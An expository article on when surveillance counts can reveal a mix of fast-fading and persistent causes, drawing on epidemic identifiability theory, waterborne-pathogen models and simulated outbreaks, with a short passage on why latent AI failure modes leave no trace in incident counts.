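# Can incident counts reveal a hidden mix of fast-fading and persistent causes? Evidence from epidemics, software and AI failures

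## What a falling count can hide

Surveillance is the routine recording of harmful events so that people can act on them. Public health agencies record infections, software companies record crashes, and several organisations now record AI failures. The result is usually a surveillance count, the total number of cases or incidents reported each week. This total can combine causes that fade at very different speeds. If most incidents come from a cause that dies away in weeks and a few come from one that lasts for years, the count drops steeply at first and then hardly at all. During the steep drop, the lasting cause is easy to miss.

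Epidemiologists have worked out in some detail when total counts alone can reveal a mix of fast-fading and persistent causes. Understanding their answer requires a little background on epidemic models, exponential decay, and what modellers call identifiability.

### What goes into a count

By March 5, 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 1,281 measles cases for the year, 145 more than a week earlier, according to ContagionLive's *Measles Update* (2026). CIDRAP's *US measles total approaches 1,300 infections* (2026) gives 2,258 for all of 2025. The 145 added cases come from outbreaks in different states, and it is impossible to tell from that number alone which outbreaks were growing and which were shrinking.

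Counts also miss cases. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* distinguishes two ways this happens. Some infected people never seek care because they have mild symptoms or none. Others see a doctor, but the surveillance system doesn't record their infection. A count is therefore the true number of cases multiplied by the share reported. A constant share lowers the curve without changing its shape, but a share that changes over time can bend the curve even when the disease hasn't changed.

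### The SIR model and R0

A compartmental model divides a population into groups and sets the rates at which people move between them. The simplest one in wide use has three groups: susceptible people (S), infectious people (I) and recovered people who are now immune (R). Dankwa, Brouwer and Donnelly (2022), in *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission*, write it like this, with N for the size of the whole population:

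dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the rate at which a person makes contacts, multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious people recover, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day, called incidence, which weekly case counts are meant to track.

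Suppose the transmission rate β is 0.4 per day and the recovery rate γ is 0.2 per day. An infectious person then stays infectious for five days on average and, while nearly everyone else is susceptible, infects an average of 0.4 people a day, or two in total. The average number of new cases one case causes when everyone is susceptible is called the basic reproduction number, R0, and in this model it equals β/γ. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

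With an R0 of 2, the number of infectious people stops growing once half the population is no longer susceptible, because each case then causes only one more. After that the number falls, although the pathogen is as infectious as at the start. So even in the simplest model, a falling count is not evidence that the cause has weakened.

In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress that R0 measures new cases per case, not the speed of spread. If β were 0.04 and γ 0.02, R0 would still be 2 and the outbreak would eventually infect the same share of people, but it would take ten times as long. R0 also depends on how people live and mix, so it is not a fixed property of a germ. Delamater and colleagues point out that the often-quoted range of 12 to 18 for measles rests on American data from 1912–1928 and data from England and Wales from 1944–1979,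 whereas a 2017 review found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3.

### Exponential decay, and an example with two sources

Late in an SIR outbreak, the number of susceptible people barely changes, so the number of infectious people shrinks by nearly the same fraction each day. This is exponential decay, in which a quantity falls at a rate proportional to its current size. If it starts at x₀ and decays at rate k, then x₀e^(−kt) remains after time t. The half-life, the time it takes for half to disappear, is about 0.69/k. It is 1.4 weeks at a rate of 0.5 a week and 69 weeks at a rate of 0.01 a week.

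Suppose incidents start at 100 a week, with 90 from a source that fades at rate 0.5 and 10 from a source that fades at rate 0.01. The analyst sees only the total. The last column shows the forecast from a single exponential drawn through the totals at weeks 0 and 4. Figures are rounded.

| Week | Fast source | Slow source | Total | Single exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
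| 4 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 1.0 |

The total has fallen by 78% at week 4, but nine incidents a week are still arriving at week 12, almost all of them from the slow source. Someone who assumed a single cause would infer from the four-week fall that the problem had a half-life under two weeks and would be nearly gone by week 12. The slow source supplied only a tenth of the count at the start, but if each source keeps fading at its current rate, it will produce about 1,000 incidents in total (10 divided by 0.01), compared with about 180 from the fast source (90 divided by 0.5).

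### Identifiability

By week 12 the total has a visible bend, and what an analyst can recover from it depends on which quantities are identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if, given the model, only one value of it could have produced the data. *Phenotypic variations in persistence and infectivity* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) uses the straight line y = (m₁ + m₂)x + b as an example in which m₁ and m₂ are not identifiable. If the measured slope is 5, m₁ and m₂ could be 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or −10 and 15, and measuring more points on the line won't narrow the choice. The data do determine the sum m₁ + m₂ exactly. A sum, product or other function of the parameters that the data determine in this way is called an identifiable combination. Finding m₁ and m₂ individually requires a different kind of measurement, such as a separate experiment that gives m₁, so that m₂ can be found by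 subtraction.

The same problem occurs with real counts. Cole (2017) describes a yearly index of lapwings, a wading bird, that covers only adults. In the model for these data, the number of young produced per adult and the share of young that survive their first year appear only as a product. A product of 0.6 could mean 1.5 young per adult with 40% surviving, or one per adult with 60% surviving. A conservationist would want to know which, because protecting nests and protecting fledglings are different jobs, but more years of adult counts would not help.

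In the SIR model, incidence alone cannot separate β from the population size N. If both double, S and I stay the same, and all the extra people are counted as recovered, every new infection happens exactly when it did before. For this reason, Dankwa and colleagues find that β is not identifiable from incidence when the population size is unknown. Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, get the same result for a model with an added stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. In that model, new infections determine the ratio β/N, but they determine β itself only if N is known. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, reports that β is identifiable from incidence, which is consistent with these results because his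 β already includes the division by N.

All of these are limits on structural identifiability, which is whether a quantity could be recovered from perfect, continuous, noise-free data. Sometimes such data narrow the quantity to a few possible values instead of one. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering*, a beginner's guide, gives the example y = 2a², where a measured y leaves a positive and a negative candidate for a. The guide calls such a parameter locally identifiable. Knowing from another source that a cannot be negative is then enough to determine its value.

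A quantity is practically identifiable if it can be estimated within useful bounds from the finite, noisy data available. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (Chen, Rapti and colleagues, 2024) cites one formal test, which is whether the estimate has a finite confidence interval. A finite interval can still be too wide to act on. Chen and colleagues note that more data points or smaller measurement errors can fix a practical identifiability problem, while a structural one requires changing the model or observing something new.

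The two-source example passes the structural test because four exact totals are enough to work out both sizes and both rates, provided the analyst knows that there are exactly two exponentials. But real counts are whole numbers and vary by chance. With counts of 100, 22, 11 and 9, the same calculation gives the slow source a half-life of 41 weeks instead of 69. If the last count is 7 instead of 9, the half-life drops below 7 weeks, and if it is 11, the slow source appears to be growing. If incidents occur independently, a count that averages nine will typically vary by about three in either direction, so chance could easily produce any of these results. Using all thirteen weekly counts would help, but the slow source loses only about a tenth of its size in twelve weeks, which leaves very little decline from which to measure a rate.

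This is an easy case, since one source fades fifty times as fast as the other. Suppose instead that 50 incidents a week come from a source fading at a rate of 0.3 per week and 50 from a source fading at 0.2. The totals at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12 are then 100, 37.5, 14.6 and 5.9. A single exponential fitted to the first two totals gives 14.1 and 5.3 for weeks 8 and 12. Both are within one incident of the true totals, and random variation would hide a difference that small. Mathematicians have long known about this difficulty. *Stabilization of parameter estimates from multiexponential decay through extension into higher dimensions* explains that when decay times are close together, many different sets of decay times and component sizes fit the same data closely.

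### Four questions to keep apart

People who look at a falling count and wonder what is behind it may be asking any of these:

- Is the cause a mix of parts that fade at different speeds?
- How large is each part?
- What mechanism produces the mix?
- Does something exist that has added nothing to the count so far?

A mix is probably easiest to detect when its causes fade at very different speeds. Nine incidents at week 12, where a single exponential predicts one, are too many to attribute to chance. But the gap rules out a single exponential only if reporting is steady. One fading source would produce the same week-12 total if the share of incidents reported had risen almost ninefold since week 4, and a large change in system use could have a similar effect. A single cause might also fade non-exponentially.

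The sizes of the parts are harder to pin down, partly because they depend on the mechanism. So far the example has assumed two separate sources, but the germs could instead come from one contaminated reservoir in which they all start out short-lived. The short-lived germs die at a rate of 0.451 a week and turn into a hardy form at a rate of 0.049 a week, and the hardy form dies at 0.01 a week. Brouwer and colleagues include this kind of conversion in their model of labile (fast-decaying) and persistent (slow-decaying) pathogens. If both forms cause incidents equally often, the weekly totals are always exactly the same as with two sources. Yet at week 0 the slow part accounts for ten incidents a week with two sources and none with conversion. A treatment at week 0 that killed only the short-lived germs would therefore end the outbreak if the hardy ones come from conversion, but would leave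 ten incidents a week if they come from a separate source.

The last question matters most for AI systems. A failure mode is a distinct way in which an AI system goes wrong. An active failure mode produces failures under current use, whether or not anyone records them. A latent failure mode exists in the system but produces no failures under current use, because its trigger is absent or too rare. The slow source in the example is active from the first week, and with enough data an analyst can find it in the totals. Adding one latent failure mode to the example, or fifty, would leave the totals unchanged at 100, 21.8, 10.9 and 9.1.

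## What perfect case counts determine, by proof

The last example had a contaminated reservoir but no people. In a real waterborne outbreak, patients keep adding germs to the water, and the number of new infections depends on how many people are still susceptible. Brouwer and colleagues modeled all of this and asked what an analyst could learn about the germs from perfect records of illness. If the analyst knows the population size, these records determine R0. They also determine the fast and slow decay rates, but not how much of the transmission comes from the persistent germs.

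### The waterborne model

In this model nobody infects anyone directly. Infectious people shed pathogens into shared water, and susceptible people become infected by drinking it. The water holds labile pathogens at concentration W₁ and persistent ones at concentration W₂:

dS/dt = −κρS(π₁W₁ + π₂W₂)

dI/dt = κρS(π₁W₁ + π₂W₂) − γI

dR/dt = γI

dW₁/dt = αηI + δ₂W₂ − (ξ₁ + δ₁)W₁

dW₂/dt = α(1 − η)I + δ₁W₁ − (ξ₂ + δ₂)W₂

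The first three equations are the SIR model with a different source of infection. Each susceptible person contacts the water κ times a day and swallows a volume ρ each time. The infectivity of a pathogen, the probability that a single one infects, is π₁ for the labile type and π₂ for the persistent type. People recover at rate γ, as before.

The last two equations track the pathogens in the water. Each infectious person adds pathogens at rate α, and a fraction η of these are labile. The removal rates ξ₁ and ξ₂ cover pathogen death and the small amount that people drink. Labile pathogens turn persistent at rate δ₁ and persistent ones turn back at rate δ₂, which brings the model's total to eleven parameters.

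Persistent pathogens may be dormant, in which case they probably infect less easily. Within days of entering water, the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* changes into a form that lasts longer and infects less easily. Brouwer and colleagues point out that published risk assessments have nevertheless used the infectivity of the original form. Nobody has measured the difference in infectivity for most pathogens, so it would be useful if we could estimate it from case records.

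### Eliminating what nobody measured

Brouwer and colleagues use a method called differential algebra to find out what the records can determine. The analyst combines the model's equations to eliminate every unobserved variable. This leaves one equation, the input–output equation, which contains only the observed quantity, its rates of change and the parameters. The analyst divides it through to make the leading coefficient 1, then reads off the other coefficients. Two sets of parameters that give the same coefficients produce the same observable behaviour.

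The two-source example from earlier is short enough to do by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the weekly incidents from each source, fading at rates k₁ and k₂, and let y be their total. Write y′ for the rate of change of y, and y″ for the rate of change of y′. Then:

y′ = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂

Adding k₂y to both sides cancels x₂:

y′ + k₂y = (k₂ − k₁)x₁

The right side fades at rate k₁, so the left side must too:

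y″ + k₂y′ = −k₁(y′ + k₂y)

Rearranging gives an equation with no hidden quantities:

y″ + (k₁ + k₂)y′ + k₁k₂y = 0

The coefficients are the sum and the product of the rates. For rates of 0.5 and 0.01, they are 0.51 and 0.005. No other pair of rates has the same sum and product. The version with conversion has the same coefficients, because its short-lived germs disappear at a total rate of 0.451 + 0.049 = 0.5 and its hardy ones at 0.01. It also starts at the same total and falls at the same initial speed, so the two versions gave identical counts.

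An epidemic takes more work because we must eliminate S as well. In the simpler model with one kind of pathogen, W, the number of new infections is I′ + γI, so S must equal (I′ + γI)/(πκρW). Substituting this into the equation for dS/dt leaves two equations in I and W. Eliminating W gives a single equation in I and its first three derivatives. The supplement to *Phenotypic variations in persistence and infectivity* gives the full equation, which has about forty terms. Its coefficients determine the recovery rate γ, the removal rate ξ and the product ακρπ. They don't determine the factors of that product separately, because many weak pathogens cause the same infections as a few strong ones. For the model with two kinds of pathogen, Brouwer and colleagues did the elimination by computer algebra.

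### What each kind of data fixes

Brouwer and colleagues use "case data" to mean the number of people infectious at each moment (prevalence). The table lists what these data determine and what further measurements would add.

| Data | Quantities determined |
| --- | --- |
| People currently infectious | γ |
| | ακρ(ηπ₁ + (1 − η)π₂) |
| | ξ₁ + δ₁ + ξ₂ + δ₂ |
| | (ξ₁ + δ₁)(ξ₂ + δ₂) − δ₁δ₂ |
| | R0/N |
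| The same, plus total pathogens (W₁ + W₂) | also α |
| | also ηξ₁ + (1 − η)ξ₂ |
| People currently infectious, plus W₁ and W₂ separately | γ, α, η, δ₁, δ₂, ξ₁, ξ₂, κρπ₁ and κρπ₂ |

In the first group, one combination describes recovery and the other four describe how the risk from shed pathogens fades. When a patient sheds a batch of pathogens, the risk it poses to a susceptible person falls over the following days as the sum of a fast exponential and a slow one. Two rates and two sizes describe this curve completely, and case data reveal it because they show how many infections follow from how many patients. The second combination is the curve's height at the start, the next two are the sum and product of its decay rates, and R0/N is the area under it divided by γ.

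The total pathogen concentration adds a second curve, which shows how much of a batch is still in the water. It has the same two decay rates, so the only new numbers are its starting height, α, and the rate at which freshly shed pathogens disappear, ηξ₁ + (1 − η)ξ₂. Brouwer and colleagues use a longer expression in place of this rate and describe it as hard to interpret. Subtracting their expression from the sum of the four rates gives the version in the table.

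Measuring the two kinds separately determines almost everything. The contact rate κ, the volume ρ and the infectivities still appear only as products, but those products are enough to calculate each kind's contribution to R0.

A laboratory test that grows bacteria in a dish can miss dormant ones, while a DNA test counts dormant and active bacteria without distinguishing them. According to the supplement, if a test detects only labile pathogens, the data determine αη instead of α, along with a different second combination. The supplement also notes that case and water data cannot show whether a test detects all the pathogens or only the labile ones, so the analyst has to learn this from the laboratory.

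Even a simplified reservoir has this problem. Suppose people shed only labile pathogens and only labile pathogens infect, which removes several unknowns. The model then has two compartments with movement in both directions, one known inflow and one measured output. Meshkat and Shiu (2025), in *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models*, report a general theorem that the rates in such a system can be recovered only if material leaves the system from at most one compartment. Pathogens die in both forms, so material leaves from both compartments and the rates cannot be recovered.

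Laboratory experiments can supply some of the missing information. Brouwer and colleagues recommend measuring how infectious persistent pathogens are, the conversion rates in both directions, and the fraction of pathogens already dormant when shed. Showing that a process hardly happens also helps. For instance, if persistent pathogens never convert back, case data determine their removal rate ξ₂ directly.

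### Different pathogens, identical outbreaks

Three sets of parameters show how much the case data leave undetermined. In all three, ακρ equals 1, and the outbreak starts with clean water and the same number of infectious people. Rates are per day, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction shed labile, η | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Labile infectivity, π₁ | 0.01 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
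| Persistent infectivity, π₂ | 0.001 | 0 | 0.000625 |
| Labile removal, ξ₁ | 5 | 2.443 | 4.52 |
| Persistent removal, ξ₂ | 0.2 | 0.15275 | 0 |
| Labile to persistent, δ₁ | 0 | 2.504 | 0.4588 |
| Persistent to labile, δ₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2212 |
| Starting risk, ηπ₁ + (1 − η)π₂ | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| Sum of the four rates | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| (ξ₁ + δ₁)(ξ₂ + δ₂) − δ₁δ₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the risk curve | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
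| R0 caused directly by persistent pathogens | 22% | 0% | 12% |

Set A has two separate pathogen populations, with no conversion between them. The risk from a batch after t days is 0.009e^(−5t) from the labile pathogens plus 0.0001e^(−0.2t) from the persistent ones. The area under the first term is 0.009/5 = 0.0018, and the area under the second is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The total is 0.0023, and the persistent pathogens contribute 22% of it.

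In set B, all pathogens start labile, and the persistent form cannot infect anyone. Labile pathogens leave their state at a rate of 2.443 + 2.504 = 4.947, and persistent ones at 0.15275 + 0.1 = 0.25275. These rates sum to 5.2, and their product minus δ₁δ₂ is 1.2504 − 0.2504 = 1.0, so the decay rates are again 5 and 0.2. The fraction of a batch that is labile after t days is 0.989e^(−5t) + 0.011e^(−0.2t). Multiplying by the infectivity of 0.0091 gives 0.009e^(−5t) + 0.0001e^(−0.2t), which is the curve from set A. Each patient therefore creates the same risk on every later day as in set A, and the two outbreaks match person for person.

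The slow part of the curve is equally large in both sets, but late infections come from persistent pathogens in set A and from pathogens that went dormant, revived and then infected someone in set B. Perfect case data thus show that the risk has a fast part and a slow part, and how big each is, but not which form of the pathogen is responsible.

This also explains how the data can determine R0 without determining its split. The formula that Brouwer and colleagues derive is equivalent to:

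R0 = (ακρN/γ)(π₁T₁ + π₂T₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the average total times that a shed pathogen spends in the labile and persistent forms. In set B, a labile stay lasts 0.202 days on average. After each stay, the pathogen has a 20% chance of turning persistent and later returning to the labile form, so it makes 1.25 labile stays on average, totaling 0.253 days. Multiplying this total by 0.0091 gives 0.0023 again. Case data determine the sum π₁T₁ + π₂T₂, but an infected person adds one to the count whichever form caused the infection.

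As with the reservoir, the difference matters for treatment. In a village of 300 people where patients are infectious for ten days, R0 is 0.0023 × 300/0.1 = 6.9 in every set. A disinfectant that killed labile pathogens the moment they entered the water but spared persistent ones would lower R0 to 1.5 in set A, where an outbreak could still grow, and to zero in set B. A treatment that killed only persistent pathogens would lower R0 to 5.4 in set A and 5.5 in set B, so for that decision it hardly matters which set is true.

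Measuring the total number of pathogens would separate set A from set B. A day after shedding, 8.8% of a batch is still in the water in set A, compared with 44% in set B. But set C matches set A on both total pathogens and cases at every moment. In set C, persistent pathogens never die and can only turn back into labile ones. They directly cause 12% of R0, compared with 22% in set A, and because patients shed no persistent pathogens, the disinfectant would stop the outbreak. Telling C from A would require measuring the two forms separately, for example by checking whether a tenth of freshly shed pathogens are already persistent, as in set A.

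*Spatial dynamics and the basic reproduction number of the 1991–1997 Cholera epidemic in Peru* shows a similar pattern in real data. It was difficult to separate infections caught from other people from infections caught from the environment, but a combined R0 could still be estimated.

### New cases reveal less than current cases

Most surveillance records new cases, not prevalence (the number of people currently ill), and new cases determine slightly less. Alsammani analyses a model with one kind of pathogen, which people can catch from the water or from each other. In this model, prevalence determines both the recovery rate and the rate at which pathogens disappear from the water, but new cases determine only the sum and product of these rates. The analyst can therefore calculate the two values but cannot tell which one is the recovery rate.

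Alsammani checked this by simulating two epidemics. In the first, people recovered at a rate of 0.5 and pathogens disappeared at 0.25. The second swapped these rates and adjusted the strength of environmental transmission and the starting conditions to match. The curves of new cases differed by less than one part in ten trillion of the population, but the share of people infected at a given time differed by up to nine percentage points.

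The same swap works in set A, where people are infectious for ten days and persistent pathogens last five days on average. If people were instead infectious for five days and persistent pathogens lasted ten, suitable infectivities would give exactly the same new cases, and R0 would still be 6.9. Doctors can usually distinguish these two possibilities by studying how long patients are infectious.

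A fitting program can swap two rates without the error being noticed. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, study a model in which people pass through a stage of being infected but not yet infectious. Even prevalence data can fail to show which of two rates is the rate of leaving that stage and which is the recovery rate. They generated data with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, then ran a standard fitting routine from a million different starting guesses. About 80% of the guesses, including many close to the right answer, led to the wrong order, 0.1 and 0.3.

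The two answers imply different population sizes. By the paper's formulas, the wrong one needs three times as many people in total. Anyone who knew the population size could reject it immediately, but no amount of extra case data would rule it out.

### Unreported cases and earlier immunity

The results so far assume that every case is counted and everyone starts out susceptible. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2025), in *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting*, prove that dropping both assumptions leaves R0 itself undetermined, even with a single kind of pathogen and direct transmission.

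They start from an SIR model with a known population size n and recovery rate γ. Let p be the fraction of infectious people who are reported, m the fraction of the population immune at the start, and β the average transmission rate. Write J for the number of reported infectious people. The proof begins by combining the model's equations into one for J:

dJ/dt = J · [β(1 − m) − (β/p)J(0)/n] · e^(−(β/p)C/n) − γJ

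C is the running total of J over time and starts at zero. The three unknowns appear only in the combinations β/p and β(1 − m). If two sets of parameters agree on both combinations and on the initial number of reported cases, they give the same equation for J and therefore the same curve.

The converse also holds. If two curves are identical, their terms in square brackets must be equal, because the exponential is 1 at time zero. The exponentials must then match at all later times, so β/p must be equal, and so must β(1 − m).

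For example, suppose β is 1.9, 40% of cases are reported and 30% of people are already immune. Time is in infectious periods, so γ is 1 and R0 equals β. The combinations are 1.9/0.4 = 4.75 and 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33. An analyst who assumed no earlier immunity would fit the same reported cases perfectly with an R0 of 1.33 and 28% reporting. In both versions about 13% of the population become reported cases, but the true share infected is about 32% in the first and 45% in the second. (The journal version of the paper, Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, gives an R0 of 1.14 and 24% reporting for the second set. Those numbers don't satisfy the theorem's second condition, which requires 1.33.)

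The reported cases do determine the effective reproduction number, the average number of new cases per case given existing immunity, which is 1.33 in both versions. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen reach the same conclusion for their model. If the reporting rate is unknown but constant, an analyst can still recover the effective reproduction number at any time, but not R0. The effective number is enough to tell whether an outbreak is growing, but predicting what would happen in a town with less immunity requires R0.

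Knowing any one of β, p and m determines the other two. Bergström and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated epidemics in a population of 10,000, adding a survey of 1,000 people to the reported cases. The estimates of R0 averaged 1.88 (standard deviation 0.09) when the survey measured immunity at the start, and 1.82 (standard deviation 0.29) when it measured the share of infections reported at the peak. The second survey gave less precise estimates because relatively few people are infectious at any one time, even at the peak.

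Alsammani describes a proof by Pant and colleagues that one extra measurement can be enough to identify an SIR model with an unknown population size. New case counts alone leave some of the model's parameters undetermined, but adding a single exact count of recovered people, at one moment, makes them all identifiable.

The waterborne model has the same weakness. Doubling the numbers of susceptible people, infectious people and pathogens, while halving both infectivities and the share of cases reported, leaves the reported curve unchanged. If the population is large enough to include the extra susceptible people, the analyst cannot rule out the doubled version without knowing how many people were immune at the start. Brouwer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every infectious person is counted.

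### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs assume that the model's equations are correct, that populations are closed and mix evenly, and that rates stay constant. Bergström and colleagues also assume that the share of cases reported never changes. They acknowledge that in reality it probably does, and suggest that several surveys during an outbreak would then be necessary. They also note that if only infectious people are observed, the SIR model cannot be distinguished from a version in which immunity wears off, so case data may not even be enough to determine which equations to use. Meshkat and Shiu consider structural identifiability more or less solved for models of moderate size, since software can do the algebra. They think the harder problem is that biologists often don't know the precise model.

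Brouwer and colleagues also assume that a person's risk is proportional to the number of pathogens swallowed. This relationship can be uncertain, so *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* fits several versions of it to simulated monthly cases of cryptosporidiosis, a waterborne illness. All of them fit the cases reasonably well, but they imply very different concentrations of pathogens in the water. Measurements of the water show which versions are wrong.

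Proofs of identifiability usually hold for almost all parameter values, but there can be exceptions. For example, if patients shed only labile pathogens and none ever convert, there are no persistent pathogens, so their death rate can't be estimated from any data. Starting conditions can also create exceptions. A general result may not apply when the water starts clean, although the match between sets A, B and C can be checked directly.

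The supplement to the 2019 paper treats every coefficient of the input–output equation as identifiable, but according to Alsammani, this older rule is too strong. In his example, x is constant and an analyst observes both x and θx + θ². If the observed values are 1 and 6, θ could be 2 or −3, even though it appears as a coefficient. A second experiment with a different x would determine θ. Such exceptions seem to be rare, since a check for this problem failed only once in one collection of test models.

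That caveat affects only claims about what data can determine, because one pair of parameter sets with identical curves is enough to prove that data cannot determine the parameters. The negative results also apply to real surveillance, since weekly counts cannot separate set A from set B if perfect records cannot. The positive results may not apply. In set A, for example, the slow part of the risk begins at about one ninetieth the size of the fast part, so real counts might not reveal it.

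## What simulated outbreaks show about real, noisy counts

Researchers can't easily use a real outbreak to test whether noisy counts can reveal a slowly fading part of the risk, because nobody knows the true decay rates. They therefore simulate an outbreak by choosing the true values and generating noisy counts from them. They then fit a model to the counts without using those values, and compare its estimates with them.

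*Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (Mattamira and Prosper Feldman, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers solve the model's equations with chosen values, add random noise to make many artificial datasets, fit the model to each one, and measure how widely the estimates scatter. There is no agreed cutoff for too much scatter, but one common rule is that if the counts have 10% noise, the estimates should be off by less than 10% on average. Researchers can also generate data with one model and fit another, to see whether they would notice that the fitted model is wrong.

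How a simulation models noise strongly affects how reliable its confidence regions are. Many studies add a separate random error to each day's count, but chance in a real epidemic accumulates. If the first few patients happen to infect nobody for a week, the whole curve arrives late. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman simulated SIR epidemics in which every infection and recovery happened at random, mostly in a population of 1,000. They built 68% confidence regions, which should contain the true values in about 68% of trials. Regions based on 10% independent noise contained them in 0% to 28% of trials, depending on the disease, compared with 63% to 77% for regions based on fully random epidemics. The shortfall was worst when R0 was low, and it should matter less in large populations, where chance averages out.

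Most of the simulations below use independent noise, which probably makes estimation look easier than it is, so failed estimates in them are more convincing evidence than successful ones.

### A Shigella outbreak in a village of 1,000

Brouwer and colleagues simulated an outbreak of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in a village of 1,000 people who drink untreated lake water. They used their two-phase model with an R0 of 1.3 and an average infectious period of six days. Labile pathogens last just under five hours on average and persistent ones about five days, but a persistent pathogen is only a hundredth as infectious as a labile one. Almost all the pathogens that patients shed are labile, and about 1% of these become persistent before dying.

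Brouwer and colleagues generated biweekly case counts from a two-phase model, then fitted a model with only one kind of pathogen to them. The one-pathogen model fitted well, and the correct two-phase model barely improved on it, so the fit would have given a researcher no reason to suspect a second kind.

The one-phase model's estimates were also very uncertain. Its estimate of a pathogen's average survival time was 0.063 days (an hour and a half), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0052 to 0.76 days (seven minutes to eighteen hours). The interval for ακρπ, which measures how much risk freshly shed pathogens create, was equally wide.

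These two errors offset each other. Multiplying the low end of either interval by the high end of the other gives 0.00021 both times, close to the true value of 0.00022. Pathogens that die within hours never build up, so the amount in the lake follows the number of infectious people. Halving the survival time and doubling the starting risk therefore produces almost the same infections. The counts still determine the product of survival time and starting risk, so the estimates imply an R0 of about 1.3.

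A mix was very hard to detect in this case because persistent pathogens directly contributed only 0.0032 to the R0 of 1.30. In a village of 1,000, an outbreak with that R0 infects about 420 people. Persistent pathogens would have infected about one of them, too few for any analysis of case counts to detect. A persistent type that caused a fifth of the infections might have been easier to detect, but Brouwer and colleagues did not simulate one.

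They then simulated a laboratory experiment that follows a sample of freshly shed pathogens as it decays. The bend in the curve is visible because no patients are adding new pathogens. From this experiment, they estimated the sum and product of the two decay rates as 5.24 and 1.01 (the true values were 5.25 and 1.02). Using these results with the case counts, they estimated a starting risk of 0.00118 (the true value was 0.00109), with an interval from 0.00102 to 0.00136. The top of the interval was now 1.3 times the bottom, compared with about 146 times in the one-phase fit. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) proposes an index of practical identifiability based on the logarithmic span of a confidence interval, which is the same kind of comparison.

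The experiment still could not show which form was infecting people. Counting labile and persistent pathogens separately gave good estimates of all four removal and conversion rates. But when Brouwer and colleagues combined these with the case counts, they estimated that patients shed 72% of pathogens in labile form, while the true figure was 99.999%. Their estimate of the persistent type's infectivity was also six times too high, though they call only the first error substantial.

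Together, these errors would mislead a risk assessment. Putting the estimates into the formula for R0 attributes about a third of transmission to persistent pathogens, when they caused only 0.25%. A further study of what patients shed would bring the estimated share down to about 1%.

### How long vaccine protection lasts

Vaccine protection can also be a mix, since some people lose it within months and others keep it for years. Simulated counts were considerably more informative about this mix. In *Immunological heterogeneity informs estimation of the durability of vaccine protection*, Domenech de Cellès, Wong and colleagues (2022) simulated COVID-19 in Germany during the year after vaccination began. Their simulated daily case reports covered eight age groups and included half of clinical infections and 5% of milder ones.

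The simulated vaccine's protection lasted an average of either 0.85 or 2 years. The duration varied between people, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 50%, 71% or 100%. Each combination had ten simulated scenarios with different patterns of transmission over the year.

The table gives the number of scenarios in which the data put an upper limit on the mean duration. In the others, the data could not rule out a mean of 50 years, the longest tested. The analyst is assumed to know the coefficient of variation.

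| Mean duration | Variation between people | Six months of data | One year of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 50% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 2 years | 71% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 years | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.85 years | 50% | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.85 years | 71% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.85 years | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Domenech de Cellès and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a year of data and the variation unknown. For the 0.85-year vaccine, they recovered the true level in all ten scenarios when it was 100% and in five when it was 50%. For the two-year vaccine, they recovered it in eight scenarios when it was 100%, but when it was 50%, nearly every assumed level fitted equally well.

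More variation in how long protection lasts makes estimation easier, which Domenech de Cellès and colleagues attribute to timing. When durations vary more, the first losses come sooner, so susceptible people accumulate faster and cause more infections during the study. In the researchers' words, such vaccines leave "stronger dynamical footprints" in the counts. More variation can also cause more people to lose protection during the study. With a two-year mean, 39% lose it within a year when variation is 100%, but only 14% do when it is 50%. To test whether this difference explained the result, the researchers chose the 0.85-year mean so that 68% or 69% would lose protection within a year at every level of variation, and found that greater variation still helped.

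The share of people who lost protection early could often be estimated even when the full duration of protection could not. For the two-year vaccine with 50% variation, a year of data gave no upper limit on the mean duration in eight of the ten scenarios. Yet estimates of the share losing protection within a year were off by an average of only 5.1 percentage points, and by 1.4 points at 100% variation. First-year infections are direct evidence of first-year losses but contain very little information about people who will still be protected in year three.

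A health agency planning booster doses could use that early share, but only cautiously, because an error of five percentage points is large when the true share is 14%. Assuming too much variation made the estimates worse, averaging 8 to 11 points too low.

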